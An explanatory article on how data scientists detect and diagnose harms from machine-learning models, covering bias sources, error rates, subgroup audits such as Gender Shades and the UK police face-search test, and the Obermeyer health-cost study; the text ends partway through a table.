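# How data scientists investigate and diagnose harms caused by machine-learning models

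## Harms, error rates and the stages at which a fault can enter

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its rules from recorded examples instead of from a programmer. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to spot patients at risk, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Many people also ask questions of language models, the programs behind chatbots. A harm is a bad effect on people that a model's output helps cause. Harms are distinct from errors, since not every error hurts someone and even an accurate model can cause harm. Data scientists first try to detect a harm, by establishing that it exists, and then to diagnose it, by finding the part of the data, training, model or use that produced it.

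An invented case shows why diagnosis is hard. A bank has a model that estimates each applicant's risk of default from records of past loans, and the bank refuses anyone whose score exceeds a limit. A debt adviser in one town notices that the bank keeps refusing people with steady wages and no missed payments, while people much like them in the next town get their loans. The adviser may well be right that something is wrong, but an investigator would have to choose between at least these explanations:

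- The bank had lent to very few people in the town, so the model had little to go on.
- The local branch recorded any payment two days late as a default. Other branches waited three months.
- Banks avoided the town for decades, its households have thin savings as a result, and they really do default more often.
- Many residents do seasonal work, so an empty account in March is normal there and a warning sign elsewhere.
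- The training procedure aimed at the best accuracy over all applicants, and one small town barely moves that figure.
- The bank tested the model on city customers and never saw the problem.
- The scores were fine, but loan officers in that town treated "unsure" as "no".
- Nothing is wrong with the model. The refused applicants carry a risk that the adviser cannot see, or the adviser happened to meet an unlucky dozen.

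Several of these explanations can be true at once, and they require different fixes. Retraining on more loans from the town might remedy a shortage of data, but it would not help if the cause were a branch with strict bookkeeping.

### Detection, diagnosis and responsibility

Arguments about such cases also tend to involve the question of who should answer for the harm. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) adopt the view from moral philosophy that blame requires both causation and fault. A diagnosis can establish causation, but it does not show that anyone was at fault. People may also have to answer for a harm they did not cause directly, and Cooper and colleagues mention corporate officers and the officials who buy a system. They also describe a problem of "many hands", in which one group frames the task, others collect the data, choose a type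 of model, tune it and monitor it, and much of the software may come from another company.

Under the European Union's new product liability directive, which covers software and AI systems, a court could hold a manufacturer liable for a harm even if no engineer ever found its origin. Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) gives 9 December 2026 as the latest date for enforcement. A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, according to a summary from the European Parliament. But courts must presume the defect or the link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely, as the legal blog Product Law Perspective (2026) explains. Data scientists' methods help to detect and diagnose harms, but fault and liability also depend on evidence about what people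 knew and what they owed to one another.

### Allocative and representational harm

The refused borrowers suffer an allocative harm, in which a system withholds opportunities or resources from certain people or groups. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) contrasts this with representational harm, in which a system stigmatises or stereotypes certain people or groups. Both terms go back to a 2017 paper by Solon Barocas and colleagues. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) divides allocative harm into lost opportunity and economic loss. A refused loan would be a lost opportunity, and an unjustified interest rate would be an economic loss.

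*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) gives an example of representational harm: image searches for "doctor" that return more men than women. The harm is in what people come to believe about who can be a doctor, which is much harder to count than loan refusals.

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, try to define representational harm precisely by separating what a system does from its effect on the world. In speech act theory, "Can you pass the salt?" is a string of words, a request, and also the cause of the salt being passed. A language model likewise performs an act when it produces a stereotyping sentence, and the harm is the effect of that act, chiefly the entrenchment of a social hierarchy. This scheme is awkward for an investigator because it treats the entrenchment as happening when the model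 produces the sentence, so anyone who accepts the definition needs no further evidence of that harm. They would still need separate evidence that readers were distressed or changed their beliefs.

In addition to allocative and representational harm, *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) lists quality-of-service harm, where a product works worse for some people than for others. It reports no consensus on a full taxonomy. Representational harms often contribute to allocative ones, according to *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022). For example, a recruiter with a stereotyped idea of what an engineer looks like may reject a candidate who does not fit it.

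### How a predictive model is made

Suresh and Guttag also use a loan model as their running example. Its makers first decide whom the model is for, such as everyone in a state who might apply, and collect data on a sample of them. The data for each person includes features, such as income and existing debts, and a label, which is the recorded answer the model has to predict. In this example, the label is whether the person paid back an earlier loan. The makers then fill gaps in the data and put the figures on a common scale. If they have data on 1,000 people, they might train the model on 600, use 100 to choose between versions of it, and keep 300 for a final test.

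Training adjusts the model to bring its outputs as close as possible to the labels, according to a chosen measure called the objective. The output is usually a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to pick the threshold at which a score becomes a refusal. The model may then be used on people unlike those in the sample, a mismatch known as distribution shift.

Suresh and Guttag write this process as a chain of functions. *X* stands for the traits of people that matter, and *Y* stands for what the bank really wants to know about them.

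- *s* picks, from the whole population, the people who end up in the data.
- *r* and *t* turn *X* and *Y* into what the database holds: recorded features *X′* and labels *Y′*.
- *f* is the model itself, a function from *X′* to *Y′* that training produces.
- *k* computes a performance figure for *f* on some set of test data.
- *h* turns a prediction, plus whatever else the loan officer knows, into a decision.

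### Seven sources of harm

Each of the seven sources that Suresh and Guttag distinguish has a place in this chain. *Historical bias* is present in *X* and *Y* themselves, before any data is collected. Their example is word embeddings, lists of numbers that a program computes from large collections of text to represent the meanings of words. The embedding for "nurse" lies close to those of words for women, and the one for "engineer" lies close to those of words for men. The embeddings may reflect the text accurately and still pass the stereotype on to every product that uses them. The town with thin savings is also a case of historical bias, because the harm remains even though the records are correct.

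*Representation bias* comes from *s*, or from a poor initial choice of population. About 45 percent of the 1.2 million labelled images in ImageNet come from the United States, 1 percent from China and 2.1 percent from India. Models trained on ImageNet were significantly worse at recognising, for instance, a bridegroom in images from Pakistan or India.

*Measurement bias* comes from *r* and *t*. A label is often a proxy for what the makers care about, as arrests are for crimes in some risk scores that courts use. A proxy causes bias when it works differently for different groups. Suppose a company judges factory workers by the number of errors that inspectors observe, and inspects one site more often than the rest. Inspectors will find more errors at that site even if its workers make no more than others, and the company may then use the result to justify still more inspections. The branch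 with the two-day rule has the same fault.

*Aggregation bias* arises when a single *f* serves groups for whom the same input means different things. Desmond Patton's research team studied Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago and hired people from the community to interpret them. Phrases that would suggest aggression elsewhere turned out to be lyrics by a local rapper. A general social media model would have misread them, much as the bank's model misreads an empty account in March.

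*Learning bias* lies in how training arrives at *f*. When engineers shrink a model to save memory, its limited capacity goes to the most frequent patterns in the data, and performance suffers most on rarer kinds of people or objects. *Evaluation bias* lies in *k* or its test data. Dark-skinned women make up only 7.4 percent of the pictures in Adience and 4.4 percent in IJB-A, two common face benchmarks, so a product could fail badly on them and still score well. Unlike the other sources, evaluation bias mostly fails to catch faults instead of creating them. *Deployment bias* belongs to *h*. For example, courts have used scores designed to predict reoffending to help set sentence lengths.

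Two hypothetical scenarios from Suresh and Guttag show why these distinctions matter. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, which improves. Her co-worker has a model that rates job applicants from their résumés and rarely rates women as suitable. He also adds many more women to the data, but nothing changes. His labels are ratings by human assessors who marked women down, and the new résumés go through the same *t*. The symptoms look alike, but adding data helps only the heart-attack model because only that model has a fault in *s*.

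The seven categories overlap, as Suresh and Guttag acknowledge, so real faults are often hard to assign to just one. Stale records, for example, could count as a sampling problem or a measurement problem depending on who describes them. The scheme also lists possible causes without ranking them. A failed repair is some evidence against the cause it targeted, but weak evidence if the repair was too limited. Adding fifty résumés might change nothing even if a shortage of data was the problem.

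### How a language model is made

A language model goes through more training than a loan model, in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous collection of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the ones before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that this gives a model broad knowledge without making it follow instructions. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically instructions paired with good responses. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, each output receives a score called the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

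The score can come from human preferences or from an automatic check. For the open model described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a program checked answers to mathematical problems against known solutions and ran the model's code against test cases, giving a reward only if the code passed all of them. A reward signal can fail in the same way as a proxy label, since code can pass every test and still do the wrong thing for its user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers add filters, web access and other software to a model before release, so a chatbot's harmful answer may be partly due to a filter that failed or a web page that the system retrieved.

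Faults can also carry over from one stage to the next. Developers often train a separate reward model to imitate human preferences and assign the scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces biases in such models back to the pretrained models they were built on. When investigators find a skewed reward signal, the original fault may therefore lie in an earlier stage.

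Investigators can trace a fault to a stage of training when developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints from fairly small open models. They used pairs of sentences that differ in a word, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent, and measured how often a model favoured the stereotype. In one OLMo 2 model, the score rose mostly during about the first 7 percent of pretraining and changed little through all the later stages. This is good evidence of when the bias arose but doesn't establish which texts caused it, although the scores did correlate with how often the words occur together in the training text. A preference between two ready-made sentences is also only indirect evidence of what a finished chatbot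 writes to a user. Chance affected the results too, since scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by more than 19 percentage points across ten training runs that differed only in their random seed.

Outsiders can rarely trace a commercial model's answers to specific training texts. Anthropic, for example, describes the training data of Claude Opus 5 as a proprietary mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. This description is too general to link a given answer to a particular text.

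### Counting errors

For a model that sorts people, detection usually begins with a table called a confusion matrix. Suppose the bank runs a trial in which it grants loans to 100 applicants regardless of their scores, and 20 default. The base rate, the share of the group for whom the predicted thing is true, is therefore 20 percent. The model had flagged 24 of the 100 as likely to default.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
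|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Repaid | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the model flags. Eighty people repaid and the model flagged 12 of them, so the rate is 12/80, or 15 percent. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the predicted outcome whom the model misses. Twenty people did not repay and the model missed 8 of them, so the rate is 8/20, or 40 percent. The *false discovery rate* is the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly. The model flagged 24 people, 12 of them wrongly, so the rate is 12/24, or 50 percent.

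The first rate and the last both include the same twelve people, whom the model would refuse although they would have repaid. The bank, which reports that its model would turn away fewer than one in six good customers, and the debt adviser, who meets only people who have been refused and replies that half of them would have repaid, are both right. Accuracy helps neither side much, because the model is right about 80 people out of 100, and so is a model that flags nobody.

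The rates also depend on the threshold. If the bank refuses only the ten applicants with the highest scores, and seven of them defaulted, the false positive rate drops to 3/80, just under 4 percent, while the false negative rate rises to 13/20, or 65 percent. Applicants and lenders will disagree about whether that is an improvement. Comparing studies also requires checking which outcome each one counts as "positive". In Suresh and Guttag's loan example, it is the recommendation to lend, so a refused applicant who would have repaid is a false negative there and a false positive here.

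All these figures depend on the labels being correct. Suppose that five of the twelve flagged "defaulters" had only paid two days late at the strict branch. Then 85 people repaid and the model flagged 17 of them, so the false positive rate is 20 percent instead of 15, and the false discovery rate is 71 percent instead of 50. In the branch's own records, those five refusals would still count as correct.

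## Measuring a model's errors group by group

The confusion matrix for the bank's 100 trial applicants combines all the towns, so it cannot show whether the model treats one town worse than another. To find out, an investigator makes a separate matrix for each town and compares the rates. Data scientists call this disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting a model's performance separately for each subgroup. A subgroup is a part of the population defined by one or more traits.

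### Groups, metric, test data and uncertainty

The investigator has to choose the groups and what to compare each one with. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each subgroup with everybody outside it. A comparison with the overall average would understate a large group's disadvantage. For example, if a model gets 20 percent of women and 10 percent of men wrong, and there are as many women as men, the error rate for women is 10 points higher than for men but only 5 points higher than the average.

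The right metric depends on how people use the model's output. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, choose metrics for three kinds of hospital model. A model that picks patients for extra support after discharge does most damage when it misses someone, so they would compare false negative rates. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also does most damage by missing people, but staff start to ignore alarms that go off too often, so the comparison has to hold the alarm rate fixed. When a model estimates the chance of dying in hospital, doctors and families use the number itself to discuss treatment. Roy and colleagues therefore give priority to calibration, which means that 20 percent of the patients given a 20 percent risk do die in hospital. A model could rank the patients within each group perfectly and still give one group risks that are all too high.

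The test data must include enough people from every group, have trustworthy labels, and come from conditions like those in which the model will be used. The investigator also needs a measure of uncertainty, usually a 95 percent confidence interval. This is a range computed by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 samples.

### Gender Shades

In a well-known early example, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a face is male or female. Existing test sets contained few dark-skinned women, so they built a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and their members cover a wide range of skin colours. The error rates, in percent, were:

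| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Each of the three companies could have advertised an accuracy of about 90 percent, even though darker-skinned women made up 21 percent of the portraits and between 61 and 72 percent of the errors. Splitting the results by one trait at a time would also have been misleading. Face++ was less accurate on darker faces than on lighter ones, but it was as accurate on darker men as on lighter men, and nearly all its errors on darker faces were on women.

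The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the photographs were consistent and members had both lighter and darker skin. The programs misclassified 24 to 36 percent of the darker women there and none of the lighter women. Photo quality is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but Buolamwini and Gebru do not conclude that skin colour itself was the cause. Darker skin may go along with facial shapes or styles of gender presentation that were rare in the training data, and error rates alone cannot show which of these factors caused the mistakes.

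The paper mislabels its error rates, which matters when comparing them with other studies. It defines the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which is normally called the false discovery rate, but the rates in the table are the share of each group that the program got wrong. Microsoft's program got 10.7 percent of the 566 women wrong, about 61, and 2.6 percent of the 704 men, about 18. It therefore called about 524 faces female, of which 505 were women. That is a positive predictive value of 96.5 percent, but the paper lists it as the true positive rate.

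### A test of the British police's search tool

British police use software about 25,000 times a month to compare a photograph of an unknown person with some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested this software and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

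The 401 volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets, and they stated their own ethnicity. The laboratory added one photograph of each volunteer to a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men, and searched for the volunteers using their other photographs. It also ran searches with the volunteer's photograph removed from the database, so that any match would be false.

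When the software always returned its best guess, it found the right person in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, and the groups hardly differed. But used this way, it also returns somebody when the right person is not in the database. Police can prevent this by setting a threshold, a minimum similarity for a match. The table gives percentages of searches.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
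|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 38.5 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 71.6 | 26.8 | 14.9 | 8.4 |

At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches, but it found the right person 97.9 percent of the time for Asian volunteers, 91.3 percent for white volunteers and 86.9 percent for Black volunteers. False matches matter more at lower thresholds. Police may treat a falsely matched stranger in the database as a suspect, and that stranger is usually of the same ethnicity and sex as the person in the photograph they are searching with. The false match does no direct harm to the person in the photograph.

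Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that false matches were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. That is the ratio at 0.80. But white women's photographs account for only about 800 of the searches, and 0.1 percent of 800 is roughly one false match. A second one would have halved the ratio. At 0.70, where every group has plenty of false matches, the ratio is about five. The disparity is large at both settings, but a ratio with almost nothing in its denominator is a bad way to express its size. (Police chiefs did raise the threshold in 2024 to reduce the bias, but they reversed the decision after the share of searches with a potential match fell from 56 to 14 percent.)

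Ten photographs of one woman are also weaker evidence than one photograph each of ten women, because a woman who resembles someone in the database is likely to trigger false matches repeatedly. The 60 Black women accounted for about 590 searches. If these were independent, the standard error (the typical distance between a sample's rate and the true one) would be about 1.2 percentage points. The laboratory gives 2.6, presumably because it counted by person.

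One of the laboratory's criteria for an equitable system is that differences between groups are not statistically significant. A test with fewer volunteers finds fewer significant differences, so it is easier to pass. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm and describes it as usable "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". That claim is more reassuring the more people were in the test.

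The laboratory tested a 2020 version of the software, which its maker, Cognitec, has updated several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. But newer software also has gaps between groups. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs continuing tests of whether programs can tell two people apart, and Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that gaps remained in September 2026. Better cameras alone will not close them. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that false matches arise mainly because two people's faces really are alike, and that they occur even with pristine photographs.

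### Small groups and many comparisons

Suppose that a model makes 10 errors among the 50 people in a subgroup. The observed error rate is 20 percent, but the true rate could be quite different. A standard method, the Wilson interval, includes every true rate *p* that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors:

|0.20 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/50)

This gives a range from about 11 to 33 percent. With 1,000 errors among 5,000 people, the range would be 19 to 21 percent.

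A simpler formula, the Wald interval, uses the observed rate in place of *p* under the square root, but it is unreliable for small groups. Only about 27 of the South African members of parliament in Gender Shades were lighter-skinned women. For zero errors among 27 people, the Wald interval has no width, which implies that the program could never fail, while the Wilson interval reaches 12 percent. In simulations, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found Wald intervals too narrow. It also found that the chance of detecting a real gap fell sharply as subgroups became more specific.

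Medical data often contain groups this small. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) examined models that read ultrasound scans of the heart. For one model, the interval for accuracy was 21.1 percentage points wide among white patients. In the other groups it was between 66.6 and 100 points wide, and a 100-point interval includes every possible accuracy.

Combining traits makes groups smaller and more numerous. Six yes-or-no traits make 2⁶ = 64 combined groups. Even if the model treats everyone alike, a test at the 5 percent level raises a false alarm one time in 20, so testing all 64 groups yields about three. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 96 percent. An investigator who also looks at broader groups, such as women over 60 regardless of the other four traits, has 3⁶ − 1 = 728 groups to test and can expect about 36 false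 alarms.

The Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms by dividing the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, so a gap in any of the 64 groups counts as significant only if its p-value is below about 0.0008. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. Both methods make real gaps harder to detect.

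The National Physical Laboratory did not correct for multiple comparisons in its police test and considered it unnecessary. It made a dozen main comparisons, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 0.004 for each. The differences in false matches between ethnic groups, and between Black women and Black men, would remain significant, with p-values below 0.001, but the overall difference between women and men would not, with a p-value of 0.025.

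Investigators also must decide which of many groups deserve attention. The toolbox in *meval* (2025) ranks groups by both the p-value and the size of the gap, and it uses special interval methods for some metrics in groups of 50 or fewer. In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) cross demographic traits with lighting, blur and accessories such as glasses, because a program that analyzes faces may fail on a certain group only in poor light. They leave out groups below a minimum size and rank the rest, and the worst group's accuracy was up to 26 points below the average. This gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the group at the bottom of a long list usually got there partly through bad luck, and new test data would tend to bring it closer to the others.

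### Searching for groups that nobody named

In all these studies, somebody decided in advance which traits to look at and how to divide people up. Search algorithms leave more of that to the data. SliceFinder, which Chung and colleagues published in 2019, looks for groups where the model's error exceeds the rest by a set minimum, where the difference is statistically significant, and which a short description can capture. SliceLine, from 2021, does a similar search faster. Both need someone to cut a quantity such as age into bands first, and a clumsy cut can hide a failing group. Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, proposes a method that does without bands, adapted from techniques for finding exam questions that are unfair to some test takers. Its main version works like this:

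1. Run the model on test data and subtract each person's actual outcome from the prediction. The result is that person's error.
2. Take one trait, such as age, and line people up from youngest to oldest. Subtract the overall average error from each person's error and keep a running total along the line. Divide the total by σ√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and *n* is the number of people.
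3. Find the point where the total is furthest from zero. If age makes no difference, the total wanders near zero, and it goes beyond 1.358 in either direction only 5 percent of the time.
4. Do this for every trait, with a Bonferroni correction. Split the people in two on the trait with the strongest result, at the point where its total was furthest from zero.
5. Repeat within each part until no trait gives a significant result or too few people remain.

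Suppose a model overestimates the risk of the youngest quarter of applicants by 0.3 on average and is right on average about everyone else. The overall average error is then 0.075, so each young applicant adds about 0.225 to the running total. With 400 applicants, the total reaches about 22.5 after the first 100. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, dividing by 0.5 × √400 gives 2.25, well above 1.358. With only 100 applicants, the same fault gives about 1.1, and the method would usually miss it.

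The running total detects systematic bias, where predictions are too high or too low for a group. A second test looks for differences in variance, which is how widely the errors scatter. It subtracts each part's average error, squares what is left, and runs the same procedure on the squares. In Debelak's example, a program that marks essays shows bias if it consistently gives non-native speakers lower marks than they deserve, and variance if it marks some of them correctly and others arbitrarily. Debelak suggests that bias may call for a change to the training objective, and that variance often means the group has too little data or poor data.

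For yes-or-no outcomes, a real gap in error between groups may not mean the model is faulty. Even a perfect risk score has widely scattered errors in a group where half the people default, and much smaller ones where almost nobody does. For this reason, *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) also compares each subgroup with a population reweighted to resemble it.

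Debelak tested FairTree on simulated essay marks with a planted bias. With two equal groups and a difference of 0.2 marks, FairTree detected the bias in 93.5 percent of simulations with 500 essays, but in only 11 percent with 100. When there was no bias, it raised a false alarm in fewer than 5 percent. It was less reliable when one group was small. With 500 essays and a difference of 0.25 marks, it detected the bias 91 percent of the time if the minority supplied 100 essays, but only 32 percent of the time if it supplied 50. SliceLine did far worse, never detecting anything at its default setting. At a more sensitive setting, it flagged some group in 94 percent of unbiased samples of 100 essays. However, Debelak invented FairTree and tested it on the kind of small difference it is designed to find.

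In further simulations, FairTree's main version correctly identified pure bias 89 percent of the time and pure variance 83 percent of the time. It also found a fault that affected only boys writing on one topic. Its diagnosis was less reliable when the program marked down one essay topic and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. FairTree detected a problem every time but identified the topic as the cause in only 66 percent of simulations, so an investigator relying on it could easily have blamed gender.

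Debelak then trained a model on US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. He added 0.35 to the predictions for everyone under 25, to create bias, and random noise to the predictions for people working more than 55 hours a week, to create variance. FairTree flagged age and working hours, but also education, where he had added no error. It correctly ignored a column of randomly shuffled ages. Its main version classified all three problems as a mixture of bias and variance, probably because the large sample made even tiny differences significant. A slower version, which shuffles people between groups thousands of times, classified both added errors correctly. When Debelak grouped age into decades, FairTree split it at 35 instead of 25, and SliceLine missed both errors and flagged men instead.

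### Three readings of a clean result

Audits often find no disparity. Roy and colleagues point out that this result has at least three possible explanations: there is no disparity, the audit examined the wrong features, or the subgroup was too small for the test to detect anything. The result looks the same in all three cases. To study them separately, the researchers created 12,000 artificial patients for each of 16 diseases and planted disparities of known origin. In one version, for disadvantaged patients, they inflated some of the readings the model relies on, which misled the model without changing anyone's true risk. In another, they flipped about 40 percent of uninsured patients' labels to imitate poor record-keeping. A third version had neither fault and served as a control.

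They measured disparity as the largest gap between any two groups in either false negative or false positive rates. To judge whether a group was too small, they estimated the smallest gap that a test at the 5 percent level would detect 80 percent of the time. This is about 2.8 × √(0.42/*n*), where *n* is the number of patients with the disease in the smallest group. The smallest age group had about 30 such patients, which gives a limit of 0.33. The observed gap between age groups was 0.11 and was not significant for any of the 16 diseases, but the test would probably have missed a real gap of that size. A gap of 0.27 between racial groups was significant for 11 diseases, while a smaller gap of 0.19 between patients with and without secure access to food was significant for all 16, because the smallest food-access group was much bigger than the smallest racial group. The formula is only a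 rough guide, since some gaps below their limit were significant for every disease.

The second reading, that the audit examined the wrong features, came up when Roy and colleagues tried to diagnose the planted faults. Their diagnostic combines two probes. One replaces the suspect features with values typical of better-off patients and measures how far the predictions move. The other measures whether predictions and labels disagree more in the disadvantaged group than elsewhere. With the right features and a single fault, the diagnostic gave the correct answer in all 144 cases. They then broke its assumptions:

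- With both faults present at once, it blamed the model in 21 of 48 runs and the labels in 27. It could give only one answer, so it was at best half right every time.
- With a fault in the model but the wrong features under suspicion, it reported no material disparity in 36 of 48 runs and blamed the labels in the other 12. It never blamed the model.

The output showed no sign of the second failure. Roy and colleagues recommend that auditors publish the smallest detectable gap and the list of suspect features with every result, which would at least let readers see how thoroughly the auditors had searched.

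Other parts of the audit were also fragile. Recalibrating the scores separately for each group improved calibration in 33 of 48 runs but narrowed the gap in error rates in only 19, so an auditor who measured only calibration might have wrongly concluded that the problem was fixed. A monitor designed to detect a widening gap over time caught 40 of 48 planted deteriorations. It also raised 27 false alarms, all in one of the three randomly generated sets of patients, so an alarm tuned on one hospital's patients may work badly at another. Because Roy and colleagues built in the gaps, their sizes do not show how large the gaps are in real hospitals, but the ways the audit failed are more likely to carry over.

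### When nobody recorded who belongs to which group

None of the models in KAISEN received patients' race, income or insurance status as an input, but the disparities still arose through other features correlated with them. Leaving such traits out of a model therefore does not make it fair, and any unfairness is harder to find if the records omit them.

The most direct remedy is to ask people which group they belong to, as in the British police test. Another is to label them afterwards. For Gender Shades, three annotators labelled gender and skin type from the portraits, names and titles, and a dermatologist assigned the final skin types on a six-point scale. Buolamwini and Gebru then merged the six types into lighter and darker, partly so that a label one step off would seldom put someone in the wrong group. Investigators may also infer group membership from other information, such as names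 and addresses. In its tests of face search, NIST has people's sex on record but uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, which misclassifies many people in countries with a history of immigration.

Wrong guesses about group membership usually make a gap in error rates look smaller. Suppose a model is wrong for 10 percent of a majority of 900 people and 20 percent of a minority of 100, and an investigator guesses membership correctly for 80 percent of each group. The guessed minority then contains 80 real members and 180 people from the majority, so most of it is misclassified. Its error rate is 34/260, or 13 percent, against 10 percent for the guessed majority, so the 10-point gap appears to be only about 3 points.

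This calculation assumes that wrong guesses about group membership are unrelated to the model's errors. If the guess relies on addresses, it will mainly pick out members of the minority who live in certain neighbourhoods. If a lending model treats those neighbourhoods unusually badly, the estimated gap can be larger than the real one. Asking a random sample of people which group they belong to would show how often the guesses are wrong and whether those mistakes are related to the model's errors, though the sample has to be large enough to include enough members of the minority.

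## Comparing predictions with what happened to people

An error rate compares a model's output with a label, so it cannot show that the label is a poor stand-in for what matters. An outcome audit sometimes can. The investigator takes a model that an organisation already uses, links each person's score to records of what happened to that person afterwards, and compares people from different groups who had the same score. If the score means the same thing for everyone, then at every score *R*

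average outcome in group A = average outcome in group B

The investigator has to choose which outcome to compare the model's scores with. Comparing them with the label the model was trained to predict shows whether they predict that label equally well for both groups. To test the label itself, the investigator needs a second outcome that is closer to what the organisation wants to know.

Few independent researchers have examined working systems in this way. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which audits five years of real decisions at a public employment agency, reports that evidence on how deployed public-sector systems behave is still limited.

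### A score for choosing patients

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one of the most widely used tools.

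The data, from a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified only as white. The software scored each patient every year, based on the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The researchers compared each score with the patient's health in the year it was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26 percent more than the 3.8 among white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The count of conditions may well understate the gap, because it includes only conditions a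 doctor has diagnosed, and Black patients made fewer outpatient visits.

An audit like this can go wrong if the score changes the outcome. Patients with high scores get extra help, and if that help made them healthier, their scores would look too high. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes this as a general problem with models that guide decisions. Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether the programme had affected their health measures and ruled out a large effect.

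"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" estimated what the disparity meant for patients by simulating a programme without it. The simulation replaced white patients above the selection threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used health records from the year being predicted, which hospitals do not have when they select patients, so the higher figure measures the disparity and is not a forecast of what better software would achieve.

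### Why the scores were wrong

The software did not use race as an input. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical cost in the coming year, as a proxy for medical need. When Obermeyer and colleagues repeated the audit with cost as the outcome, the disparity almost disappeared. At the median score, care for Black patients cost $5,147 a year and care for white patients cost $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the costs were $35,541 and $34,059.

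Both results can be true because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, and the difference was still $1,144 after the researchers accounted for which conditions they had. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

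The audit does not establish why spending differs. Obermeyer and colleagues mention several possible reasons, including poverty, which makes it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work, low trust in the health system, and prejudice among doctors. They also cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Working out how much each factor contributes would require further causal analysis, but a developer can replace the label without it.

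To test that remedy, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, on the same patients and without race as an input, changing only the label. The table covers the 3 percent of patients whom each model scored highest. It gives the percentage of all costs and conditions that these patients accounted for, and the percentage of them who were Black. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

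| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients |
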